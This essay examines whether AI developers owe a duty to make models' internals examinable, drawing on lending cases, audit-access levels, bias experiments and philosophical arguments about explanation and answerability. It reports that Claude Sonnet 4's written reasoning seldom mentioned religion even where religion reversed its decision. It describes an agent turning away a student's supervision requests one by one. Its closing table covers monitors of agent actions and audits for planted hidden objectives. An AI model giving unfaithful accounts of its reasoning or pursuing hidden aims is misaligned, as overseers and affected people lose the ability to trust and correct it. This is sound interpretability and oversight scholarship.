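# Developer responsibility for building AI systems whose internals can be examined

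## What it means to examine an AI system's internals

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on neural networks, mathematical models whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer sets during training. The internals of such a system are what lies between its input and its output: these numbers, the intermediate results it computes, and any reasoning it writes before answering. A system is examinable if its developer has built it, kept records of it, and provided access to it so that a competent person can find out how it reaches its outputs. Interpretability is the study of how a model computes its outputs, in terms people can understand and test. Developers make most of the choices that help or hinder this study, which raises the unresolved question of whether they have a responsibility to make it possible.

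A lender uses software to decide on loan applications, and the software rejects one applicant. She wants to know why, and a regulator may too. How hard it is to answer them depends on the kind of software.

### Rules, programs and trained networks

The easiest case is a short scoring rule. Suppose the lender gives one point for every $1,000 of monthly income, subtracts one for every ten percentage points of debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt repayments), and subtracts two for a missed payment in the past year. It lends to anyone who scores zero or more. The applicant earns $4,000 a month, has a ratio of 40% and missed one payment, so her score is 4 − 4 − 2 = −2. Anyone who can do this arithmetic can see that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), which compares how computer scientists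 and European law treat transparency, puts simple linear regression in the same class because a reasonably skilled person can follow how the data lead to the result. It adds that a layperson who sees only the coefficients may still learn nothing.

Ordinary software can be too long for any one person to hold in mind, but its behaviour still comes from instructions that somebody wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. If a conventional program refuses everyone with a missed payment, a programmer can find the line of code that causes this.

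A neural network also has program code, but the code specifies only how many artificial neurons there are, how they connect in layers, and how to train them. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple further step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result, which the neuron passes on, is its activation for that input. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 1.2 and −0.9, the activation is (0.5 × 1.2) + (0.2 × −0.9) = 0.42. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant, but the activations change with each application.

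Training sets the weights by correction. The network starts with random weights and processes an example; the training program then measures how far the output fell from the desired one, a quantity known as the loss, *L*. For each weight *w* the program computes a gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

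*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models go through billions or trillions of examples in this first stage, and how developers then refine the models in a second, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Nobody chooses the value of any individual weight, and during training the layers come to respond to patterns that no programmer specified, from edges to faces in an image model.

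A single activation doesn't mean anything by itself. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, the philosopher Rémy Demichelis (2024) points out that nobody can tell what the value 0.42 at neuron 456 refers to, because the network has by then mixed its inputs together many times.

Small public examples show how little of an AI system is in its code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the full algorithm for training and running a small language model (a network that continues text, the kind behind chatbots) into 200 lines. A more complete ChatGPT-style system of his takes around 8,000 lines, as the programmer Simon Willison reports, and produces a model with about 561 million parameters, or roughly 70,000 learned numbers per line of code. An examiner who read all 8,000 lines would know how the training worked but not what the model had learned from it. Demichelis recalls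 an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow around them, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Reading its code would not have revealed this, since the code would have been the same if the wolves had stood on grass.

Full access to a network does not guarantee understanding either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that designers who can watch the whole training process may still not understand how the network learns. It traces this to sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and dependence on context, which networks share with complex systems in nature. The philosopher Kathleen Creel separates three levels at which a computer system can be transparent: the rules it follows, how its parts carry out those rules, and what happened on a particular run. The scoring rule is transparent at all three. *The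 Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies her scheme to conclude that deep networks are not transparent at the first two levels, since nobody can identify their high-level rules at all. That conclusion is now somewhat too strong, because researchers have identified some of the steps. Amodei describes how they asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and followed its computation from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". He also concedes that they had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, out of what he expects are millions.

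### Four things that go by the name of transparency

People who ask for transparency may want different things. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. The groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy, but only 28% of users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These percentages are rough because respondents came from an online panel and the researchers' own networks. The survey listed 13 transparency features, ranging from warning labels to independent audits, but did not include access to a model's weights or activations.

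Much of the public argument concerns disclosure about a company's practices, such as where it gets its data, how much computing power it uses and how it tests its products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2025), scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of this sort. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. Stricter indicators and newly added companies may account for part of the drop. A lender that bought the highest-scoring model would know more about its supplier, but that would not help a rejected applicant learn why she was refused.

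Documentation of training is narrower, covering one model, and usually takes the form of a model card, a short document that accompanies the model. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a card should cover the model's architecture, its training and evaluation data, where and how the developer obtained that data, the model's limits, and the trade-offs behind its design. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of over 32,000 model cards that found this information often lacking and uneven. Vague documentation can also mislead. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the example of a hiring algorithm described with a promise of "fairness", which could equally describe a lending model and doesn't show whether the training data favoured one demographic group.

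The applicant wants an explanation of one decision, and some laws entitle her to reasons. Demichelis calls this the local approach (why did the model reject this person's application?), as opposed to the global one (what does the model generally require before it approves a loan?). Either kind of explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation that produced the output. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish explanations taken directly from a readable model's own workings, which are faithful by design, from explanations that a separate method infers afterwards, which may distort what caused the decision. An unfaithful explanation may sound as plausible as a faithful one, and the applicant can't tell them apart.

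The remaining sense is examining the computation itself, which interpretability research makes easier. An examiner records what the model computes on a given application, changes something inside it, and sees whether the decision changes. She can then test an explanation instead of taking it on trust.

Gyevnar and colleagues observe that researchers in explainable AI tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, whereas lawyers treat it as a means to other ends, chiefly working out who is to blame when a decision turns out wrong. They warn engineers against reading legal transparency requirements as design instructions. A similar caution applies to lawyers, because a complete set of model weights does not by itself explain why a system made a decision.

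### Where an examiner can look

An examiner's findings depend first on her access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and observe the results. Grey-box access is partial access between these two. Outside-the-box access covers development records, including documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests. White-box access does not include these records, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor who receives weights and source code typically does not receive the training data.

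Black-box testing is more useful than its place at the bottom of the scale suggests. An examiner can resubmit the refused application with one detail changed and see how the system behaves in practice. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* proposes this form of access as the minimum for any audit. However, its coverage is limited. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to try them all, and that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased.

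Examining a model's activations can reveal differences that a test of its outputs would miss. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3, a model whose weights anyone can download, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, so it would have passed a test of its outputs. But its activations for the two groups grew further apart from layer to layer. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back in the middle layers for 32 approved applications with White-associated names, almost all of the approvals turned into refusals. The opposite change, made to refused applications with Black-associated names, had little effect.

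The researchers found that the model carries information about race in a form that can change a decision, which is worrying if a later prompt or round of fine-tuning causes the model to use it. This does not mean that the unaltered model turned people down because of race. The approval rates rule out any large effect of that kind, and the researchers had to magnify the difference up to forty times to get this result. They could not trace the information to any single readable feature, even with access to every weight.

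The second place to look is the model's written reasoning. Many recent models produce a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer, which has the advantage of being in plain language. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested how much this text leaves out, using seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In one example, changing a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation led Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to reverse its decision. The model never cited religion in its reasoning. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the other. Across all the applications, the model approved those from minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses.

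The other six models cited religion often enough that the researchers did not count it as a hidden factor, so a chain of thought can reveal what influenced a decision. But a factor that the chain of thought doesn't mention may still have influenced the decision. If the refused applicant's file contains three paragraphs about her debts, the examiner can treat them as a lead but still needs another test to learn whether the debts were the reason for the refusal.

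Development records can show things that the finished model cannot, such as what the developer knew and whether it checked. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (July 2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student loan company Earnest had trained its underwriting models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. It also alleged that Earnest had failed to test the models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group regardless of intent. According to the office, one model used the average default rate of the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and inaccurate refusal notices kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. These remain allegations, because the settlement resolved them without a trial. An examiner with white-box access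 might have noticed the college variable, but the missing tests would show up only in the company's files.

### Who can make a model examinable

According to the Attorney General, Earnest both trained its models and used them to make lending decisions. Often, though, one company (the developer) trains a model and another (the deployer) uses it to serve people or make decisions about them. Bengio and colleagues mention a customer service chatbot that one firm designs around another firm's general-purpose model, and a bank could build a loan assistant the same way. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that firms at the customer's end of a supply chain may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every harm, and that many will need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal responsibilities.

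The developer makes most of the decisions that affect how well a system can be examined, and makes them early. It chooses the architecture, the data and the training method. It also decides whether to train the model to reason in writing, which records to keep, and whether to release the weights or sell access through an interface that returns only answers. Even a conscientious bank using such an interface cannot read the model's activations or reconstruct a log of training data that the developer never kept.

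The deployer can choose a model with open weights, as Tripathy and Buckmann did for their experiment, or decide that a scoring rule is enough. It can log the applications it receives and the answers it gives. If it fine-tunes the model on its own lending history, it becomes partly a developer and has its own records to keep. But open weights don't come with a record of how they were trained, and a deployer can choose only among the models that developers have made.

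Any duty on developers to make examination possible could be moral, professional or legal. A moral duty is owed to the people a developer's models affect, whether or not any rule demands it. A professional duty comes from the codes and standards that engineers set for their own occupation. A legal duty is one that a regulator or a court can enforce. A developer could have one of these duties without the others. Gyevnar and colleagues wrote while scholars still disputed whether European data protection law contained a right to explanation. They pointed to a broader claim to an explanation, legal or moral, that people often have when someone makes a choice that significantly affects them and that they do not understand. They argue that if a loan applicant could have asked a loan officer for reasons, the lender should not be able to cancel that claim by replacing the officer with a machine.

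## Whether developers owe a duty, to whom and how far

The refused loan applicant can claim a reason from the lender. A duty on developers to build examinable systems goes further in two ways. It binds a company that may never have dealt with her, and it concerns weights, activations and written reasoning, which she may have no use for. Philosophers have given several grounds for thinking people's claims extend that far. Some concern harm, some concern the standing of the people a system affects, and one concerns the unusual control developers have over what they build. These grounds don't all support the same duty, and a few support less than their defenders suggest.

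### Harm that testing can miss

One argument begins with the ordinary duty not to expose other people to serious risks that one could find and reduce with reasonable effort. Its premises about AI are that tests of a model's outputs miss some serious risks and that examining the model's internals would reveal some of them. On this argument, a developer who makes such examination impossible has neglected a reasonable precaution.

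Arithmetic supports the premise about testing. Suppose a lender tries a model on *n* randomly chosen applications and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 10,000 clean tests are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an error rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handled a million applications a year could make 300 serious errors annually. The calculation assumes that real applications resemble the test ones and that an error shows in the output. The experiment with Gemma 3 supports the other premise, since the model's activations carried racial information that its approval rates did not reveal.

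The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that people are less secure when they don't know the process behind a decision, because they have to allow a substantial chance that the process is unreliable, even if the decision happens to be right. He wants explanations to show whether a small change in the input would have reversed the outcome, and whether an engineer chose arbitrarily among models that perform about equally well overall but treat particular individuals differently.

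Lazar also answers the best-known objection, which the philosopher Alex John London drew from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they had good reason to, because it worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. If an opaque system finds disease more reliably than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss cases it could have caught. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports the charge that putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice".

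Defenders of readable models often cite a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The rating was accurate because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Defenders conclude that doctors need to see what a model has learned. An objector can answer that the network correctly predicted what happens under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a task it had not been tested on. Regulators could guard against this by approving each system only for specific tasks, after trials against standard care, much as they do with drugs.

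Lazar replies that the medical case has features often missing elsewhere. Researchers can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy in randomised trials, patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. A lender, by contrast, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its record of accuracy leaves out the cases that matter to them. It also doesn't share their interests.

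The objection has limits even within medicine. Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this preference gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously. Greater accuracy has no benefit if doctors ignore the system. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

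The proposal to approve systems task by task also suits a scanner that looks for one disease better than a general-purpose language model, which people will use for tasks its developer never listed. Proven reliability can replace examination where the task is narrow, the outcomes are measurable and someone has run the trials. Elsewhere the argument from harm still holds, but only in proportion to what an examination would reveal, because a method that misses most faults does little to prevent harm.

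### Reasons for the people affected

An opaque decision may wrong someone even if it was correct. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, to improve its schools. The firm Mathematica Policy Research had developed the model, which was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses their case to argue that people have a right to an explanation from institutions that hold power over them.

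On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and it must pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not burden anyone so heavily that they could reasonably reject it. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of causal explanation. Even if an algorithm were reliable, fair and trusted, its opacity would still keep people from seeing how they might change its decisions about them.

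Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need an explanation, not just evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied for a number of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most applicants who learned of such a score would not know whether it was a legitimate ground for refusal, because they would not know what the employer took it to measure or why.

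Vredenburgh therefore asks for the rule that a decision followed, with the main reasons in its favour, and a general account of what people can do to get a better result. Neither requires the full workings of the model. The Australian government's "Robodebt" system, which automatically demanded repayment of welfare benefits, assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or insecure work, so the assumption produced debts they did not owe. Anyone who knew that rule could see the mistake without reading any code. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that she also adjusts the requirement to the stakes, asking for clearer explanations and more expert help when a decision harms people or withholds entitlements.

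Her right is a claim against the decision-maker, which in Washington was the school system. But the school system could hardly explain a model that an outside firm had built and kept secret. If it owed its teachers an explanation, either it should not have used the model or the developer had to supply what the explanation required. On this argument, the developer's duty derives from the deployer's.

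Whether the duty also covers a system's internals depends on how accurate an explanation has to be. For complex networks, Vredenburgh would allow a simpler model with explicit rules to stand in, once someone has checked that its outputs match the network's on new cases. She also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful. These positions can conflict, because a stand-in that agrees with the network on 95 applications out of 100 may misdescribe the refusal in dispute. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, report the criticism that such approximations merely rationalise a decision after the fact. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Both can be right, depending on where the approximation fails. Someone may therefore need the network's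 weights to check an explanation, even though the applicant can read it without them.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions rather than to AI systems. A decision may need explaining because of its context and the harm it could do, but a system does not need explaining merely because it uses AI. For example, nobody is wronged if a program that sorts holiday photographs goes unexplained. Robbins also raises a dilemma, which the philosopher Stefan Buijsman describes as a Catch-22. An explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If they know that, they could write ordinary software that applies those considerations, and would not need machine learning.

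The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A lender can know that income and debt are acceptable considerations and that race is not, without knowing which combination of income and debt best predicts repayment. It can then learn the combination from data and still check that race plays no part. Robbins's main point is sound, and it rules out a duty to make every AI system explainable to everyone. But when a particular decision needs an explanation, whether anyone can give one depends on choices the developer made earlier, often without knowing what decisions others would use the model for.

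Other critics doubt that individual explanations do much good. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that they leave users to challenge bad decisions, that very few people use their existing rights to access their data, and that a remedy often comes too late to help. One explanation may also fail to reveal a bias that would be obvious across thousands of cases. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation* (2025), arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one.

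### Explanations for the public

Lazar avoids much of this criticism because he thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about. His premises are that power over others is normally permissible only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have authority to use it, and that a community must be able to find out whether both conditions hold. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a constable orders someone to pick up some litter. She may have been properly chosen, but Lazar argues that because nobody can establish this, the town has failed to give her any authority. He concludes that people who exercise power through computer systems must be able to explain those systems.

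He applies this to a developer. Courts in several US jurisdictions have used COMPAS, a secret algorithm from Northpointe, to help decide whom to detain before trial. Previously, no individual could influence such decisions across the country except through legislation or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive could influence them by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another. The company therefore had a kind of power over bail decisions that no single judge had, even though it made none of those decisions itself.

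A community needs to know that it could get an explanation of any decision, and that a reasonably competent citizen could use the explanation to judge whether the system follows legitimate rules. It does not need every decision explained. Lazar argues that developers should disclose what data they trained on, test whether similar cases are treated alike, and keep records that show who authorised what. Where possible, they should also build models in which people can identify how much each feature contributed to a result. Only this last measure requires anything like readable internals, since the others concern records and tests of behaviour.

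Lazar accepts that private companies and governments face different standards. He thinks a platform that enforces copyright law on the state's behalf is doing public work, so it should meet nearly the same standards as a government. A firm with ordinary market power must be able to show that it operates with the community's permission, but it may not have to meet every procedural demand. Under his argument, a developer therefore owes a lot if its model affects bail decisions or removes people's speech from a platform, but little if it sells photo-sorting software.

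### Someone to answer for the system

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen or controlled it. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do, it seems unfair to blame either, and so nobody is responsible. Helen Nissenbaum had described more familiar obstacles to accountability in 1996: many people contribute to a computer system, they treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and its owners disclaim liability. An examinable system would help with several of these obstacles, because an investigator could trace a failure to a fault and the fault to somebody's choice.

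In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) distinguishes two things that outsiders need to understand about government: the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision, and which official or institution is responsible for it. He calls this "scrutability" and treats it as a precondition of accountability. The issue already arises for public bodies that use AI. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and designated 445 of them as high-impact.

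In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap by separating blame from answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. Their example is a research leader who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Over several weeks the agent declines a student's requests for supervision, one at a time, until the student effectively has no supervisor. The leader may not deserve blame, but she owes the student an answer, which she can give by defending what happened, offering an excuse, or apologising.

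They explain this obligation with the scheme of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who sorted legal relations into matching pairs. A *power* is the ability to change someone else's obligations, and that other person has the matching *liability*. The student holds a power because her demand for an explanation obliges the leader to respond. The leader's liability to such demands comes with her role, whether or not she was at fault.

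The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that answerability extends so far. In his view a person answers only for what she had an opportunity to avoid, and she has no opportunity to avoid a harm she could not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The leader may have had no chance to stop that particular refusal, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type, by setting the agent's instructions and reviewing what it did. The same reply works against the responsibility gap, because a developer who cannot predict a model's individual outputs still chooses how to build it, what to log and whether to release it.

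In their account, the provider, the company that supplies the system, is answerable when the user did everything properly but the system failed to follow her instructions. Provider and user can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. They give the provider a separate obligation to supply a system that people can oversee, with enough information about each action for a reader to reconstruct why the agent took it. A million machine-readable justifications would not meet this standard, because no human could read them all.

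The account guarantees that someone must answer, but the answer may be uninformative. Baum and colleagues hold that the student's entitlement survives even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed, and they leave compensation to other rules. A developer could then answer with a sincere apology and no explanation. Answerability alone therefore strongly supports keeping readable logs, but it gives much weaker support to making weights and activations examinable. The case for making them examinable is stronger when the logs may be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning, for example, seldom mentioned religion even where religion had changed the decision, so a developer who relied on such reasoning could sincerely give a wronged applicant a false answer.

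### The comparison with human minds

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) support a right to explanation of some kind, but they argue that its content should match what people accept from one another. Nobody asks to inspect a loan officer's brain, though loan officers are not very transparent either. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant, so that a well-dressed young person does better than an unshaven one. People are also often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

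The proposed standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and acted reasonably on them. "I refused the loan because I thought the debts were too high" is such an explanation. It leaves out what happened in the speaker's neurons, which for most purposes people don't need to know. On this view, demands to see the inner workings of an algorithm would set a standard that no human decision-maker meets, and would often produce technical detail of no use to the person concerned.

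Research reported in The Psychologist supports part of this argument. It suggests that people delude themselves into thinking they understand human decision-makers, and that holding more accurate algorithms to a stricter standard may harm social welfare. The magazine sensibly cautions that someone must first show that the algorithms are more accurate. A contributor to Verfassungsblog defends the human standard on legal grounds, arguing that if a public agency must explain an AI-supported decision in the same ordinary language as any other, it remains fully responsible for the decision and cannot use the mathematics as an excuse.

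Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Its automatic stability system relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) uses the crash to show why explanations in terms of beliefs are sometimes not enough. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it would be accurate in its way, but it would leave out the fact investigators most needed, that the design let one faulty sensor bring down an aircraft.

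They then argue that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard than humans, because people can change how an algorithm is designed but can't rewire a loan officer's brain to make her reasons clearer, and greater control brings greater responsibility. Strong enough considerations can override this default. They also mention, without developing the point, that humans have a right to privacy that machines lack. Some networks may not be explainable in terms of beliefs. An image classifier, for example, might rely on a complicated product of pixel values that matches no belief anyone could put into words.

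The comparison with the aircraft is limited because a neural network's design would not show an investigator what the network had learned. The aircraft's stability system followed rules that engineers had written, so an investigator could find its reliance on one sensor in the design. Control over design therefore makes developers responsible for the choices they make, including whether to build in ways that help examination, but it doesn't show that they can explain every result. It is still the ground for a duty that applies most specifically to developers, because nobody else could have built the model differently.

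Zerilli and colleagues' argument still holds as a limit on how much explanation ordinary people should receive. A loan applicant may need no more explanation from a machine than from a good loan officer. But a careless officer affects the customers at one desk, while a developer's mistake can affect every lender that uses the model, and the person who has to find that mistake may need more than the applicant does.

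### What developers cannot do yet, and what examination costs

If "ought" implies "can", developers have no duty to do the impossible, and no one can yet fully interpret a large model's internals. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Demichelis thinks complete transparency is impossible in principle. He recalls Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers drew a map as large as the empire itself, which later generations found useless. An explanation of a network must also leave things out to be understandable, and those omissions may matter.

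This objection defeats a duty to make models completely transparent, but it does less damage to more modest duties. An examiner who asks whether a lending model uses race needs only a partial explanation that is accurate on that point, and such explanations are sometimes available. The developer may also have caused the inability. A company that threw away its training records cannot use their absence as an excuse. "Ought implies can" also does not excuse anyone from a duty to refrain, since a developer who cannot explain a model can still decline to sell it for use in bail hearings. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that if current designs for high-risk agents cannot meet their conditions for oversight, developers and users should defer deployment rather than relax the conditions.

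Holding a system back has drawbacks, however, as the medical objection showed, and so does making it readable. Zerilli and colleagues observe that deep networks tend to outperform the more inspectable methods that came before them, although the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has evidence that the gap is often small or absent in high-stakes uses. Examination also takes staff time and produces paperwork. Caputo describes how revising a single number in the US air quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Each procedural requirement had made some decision easier to review, but together they made the government harder to understand. A duty that developers can meet by publishing thousands of pages could likewise make AI systems harder to understand.

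Developers also have reasons to keep a model's internals secret. A bank that publishes exactly how its model works may help fraudsters get round it, and a developer that publishes its weights gives its product to competitors. In Lazar's view, the explanation is owed to the political community, so its representatives can examine the system in a secure setting, as they might examine a military system whose details would help an enemy. Vredenburgh would reduce the risk by telling people what generally causes good outcomes, such as repaying loans, and not which proxies the model happens to reward. Commercial secrecy is thus a reason to restrict who sees the internals, but a poor reason to keep them from everyone.

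The hardest risk to estimate is faster progress in AI. An engineer who learns which parts of a network are useful may be able to build a more capable one, so if capable models are dangerous, research into their internals could bring that danger sooner. Developers therefore have a reason to be careful about which findings they publish and when. This concern hardly applies to keeping records or letting an examiner check a finished model, since competitors would learn little from either. Whether interpretability research speeds up capabilities more than it improves safety is an empirical question that cannot be settled by moral argument.

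### Four versions of the duty

Four duties survive these objections, though the more demanding ones survive only with conditions.

The weakest duty is not to needlessly destroy examinability. A developer would breach it by discarding training records that cost almost nothing to keep, or by training a model to reason in a form people cannot read when this brings no benefit. Every developer can comply without reducing performance or making the records public. Even someone who cares only about proven results needs records to check them. Developers owe this duty to anyone their models might seriously affect, because nobody knows in advance whose case will need examining. The duty still allows deletion for good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of people who appear in the training data.

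A somewhat stronger duty is to prefer the readable design when it performs as well as the alternative. Both sides of the double-standard debate can accept this. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that Zerilli and colleagues agree important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible with little or no sacrifice. The two sides disagree about how often a readable design performs equally well and how to measure performance. Two lending models with the same average accuracy may make different mistakes about different people, so a developer has to compare more than the averages. The duty doesn't apply where no readable design can do the job.

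Developers may also have a duty to invest in methods of examination. They object that they cannot yet read their models, but a company that profits from selling systems it doesn't understand should help to study them if it can afford to. Developers owe this duty to the public, since no single loan applicant can insist that a developer hire another researcher. How much to spend should depend on the developer's resources and the harm its models could do, though none of the arguments establishes a figure. New methods would also help competitors, so each company has a motive to leave the work to others, which makes this duty hard to rely on without outside pressure. The worry about faster capabilities also applies most to this duty.

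The strongest version of the duty is not to deploy a system that cannot be examined. This fails as a general ban, because it would keep a well-tested diagnostic system from patients and a harmless photo sorter from everyone else. It is much more convincing for systems that make serious decisions about people who cannot avoid them, when no trial has shown that the system is reliable for that task. Even then, the duty cannot require complete understanding, which would rule out every large model. It should require that an examiner can answer the questions that a particular use raises. A lender could then use a network that nobody fully understands, provided that a competent examiner could establish why it refused an applicant and whether her race affected the decision.

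## Turning the duty into requirements and research aims

"A competent examiner must be able to establish why a model refused someone" is too vague a requirement for an engineer to build to. It needs to specify who the examiner is, what access they have, how soon they must reach an answer and how often that answer may be wrong. Without those details, an examiner would also struggle to fail a system, because almost any plausible explanation of a refusal would meet the requirement.

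One way to settle the details is to start with the decision that the answer will inform. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability work this way. It defines a finding about a model as actionable if it leads someone to do something outside interpretability research that they would not have done otherwise. The proposed action has to be concrete, and someone has to test that it works. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

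Different people can act on different kinds of explanation. A developer can use an analysis of individual training examples, and a doctor can use an explanation in terms of clinical features. An ordinary user needs a reason in everyday language, and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system.

### Who needs to examine what

A refused applicant must decide whether to contest the refusal or change something and reapply. A deployer decides whether to let a system continue what it is doing. A regulator decides whether to allow the system into use, and members of the public decide whether to believe what its developer tells them.

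The table turns these decisions into requirements for two systems, a credit-scoring model and a frontier AI agent. The agent is one of the most capable models, doing long tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser and a code editor. The deadlines and error rates are illustrative because, as Orgad and colleagues observe, interpretability has no agreed standards of success.

| Owed to | What must be examinable, and by whom | Credit-scoring model | Frontier agent | Research aim |
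|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The reasons for one decision. The deployer gives them; an independent expert checks disputed ones. | Reasons arrive with the refusal. At most 1 in 1,000 is false. | A reconstruction of the harmful action arrives within 30 days, with a stated level of confidence. | Faithful explanations of single decisions |
| Deployer | What the system is doing and why. The deployer's own staff examine it. | Staff can rerun any past decision within a day and get the same result. | Staff get an alert before any irreversible action. The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 staged violations. | Preserved readability |
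| Regulator | Whether the model relies on forbidden factors or pursues aims nobody gave it. An auditor with white-box access examines it. | Before launch and after each retraining. Removing racial information changes at most 1 decision in 1,000. | Before internal use as well as before release. Auditors miss at most 1 in 20 planted objectives. | Detection of hidden objectives |
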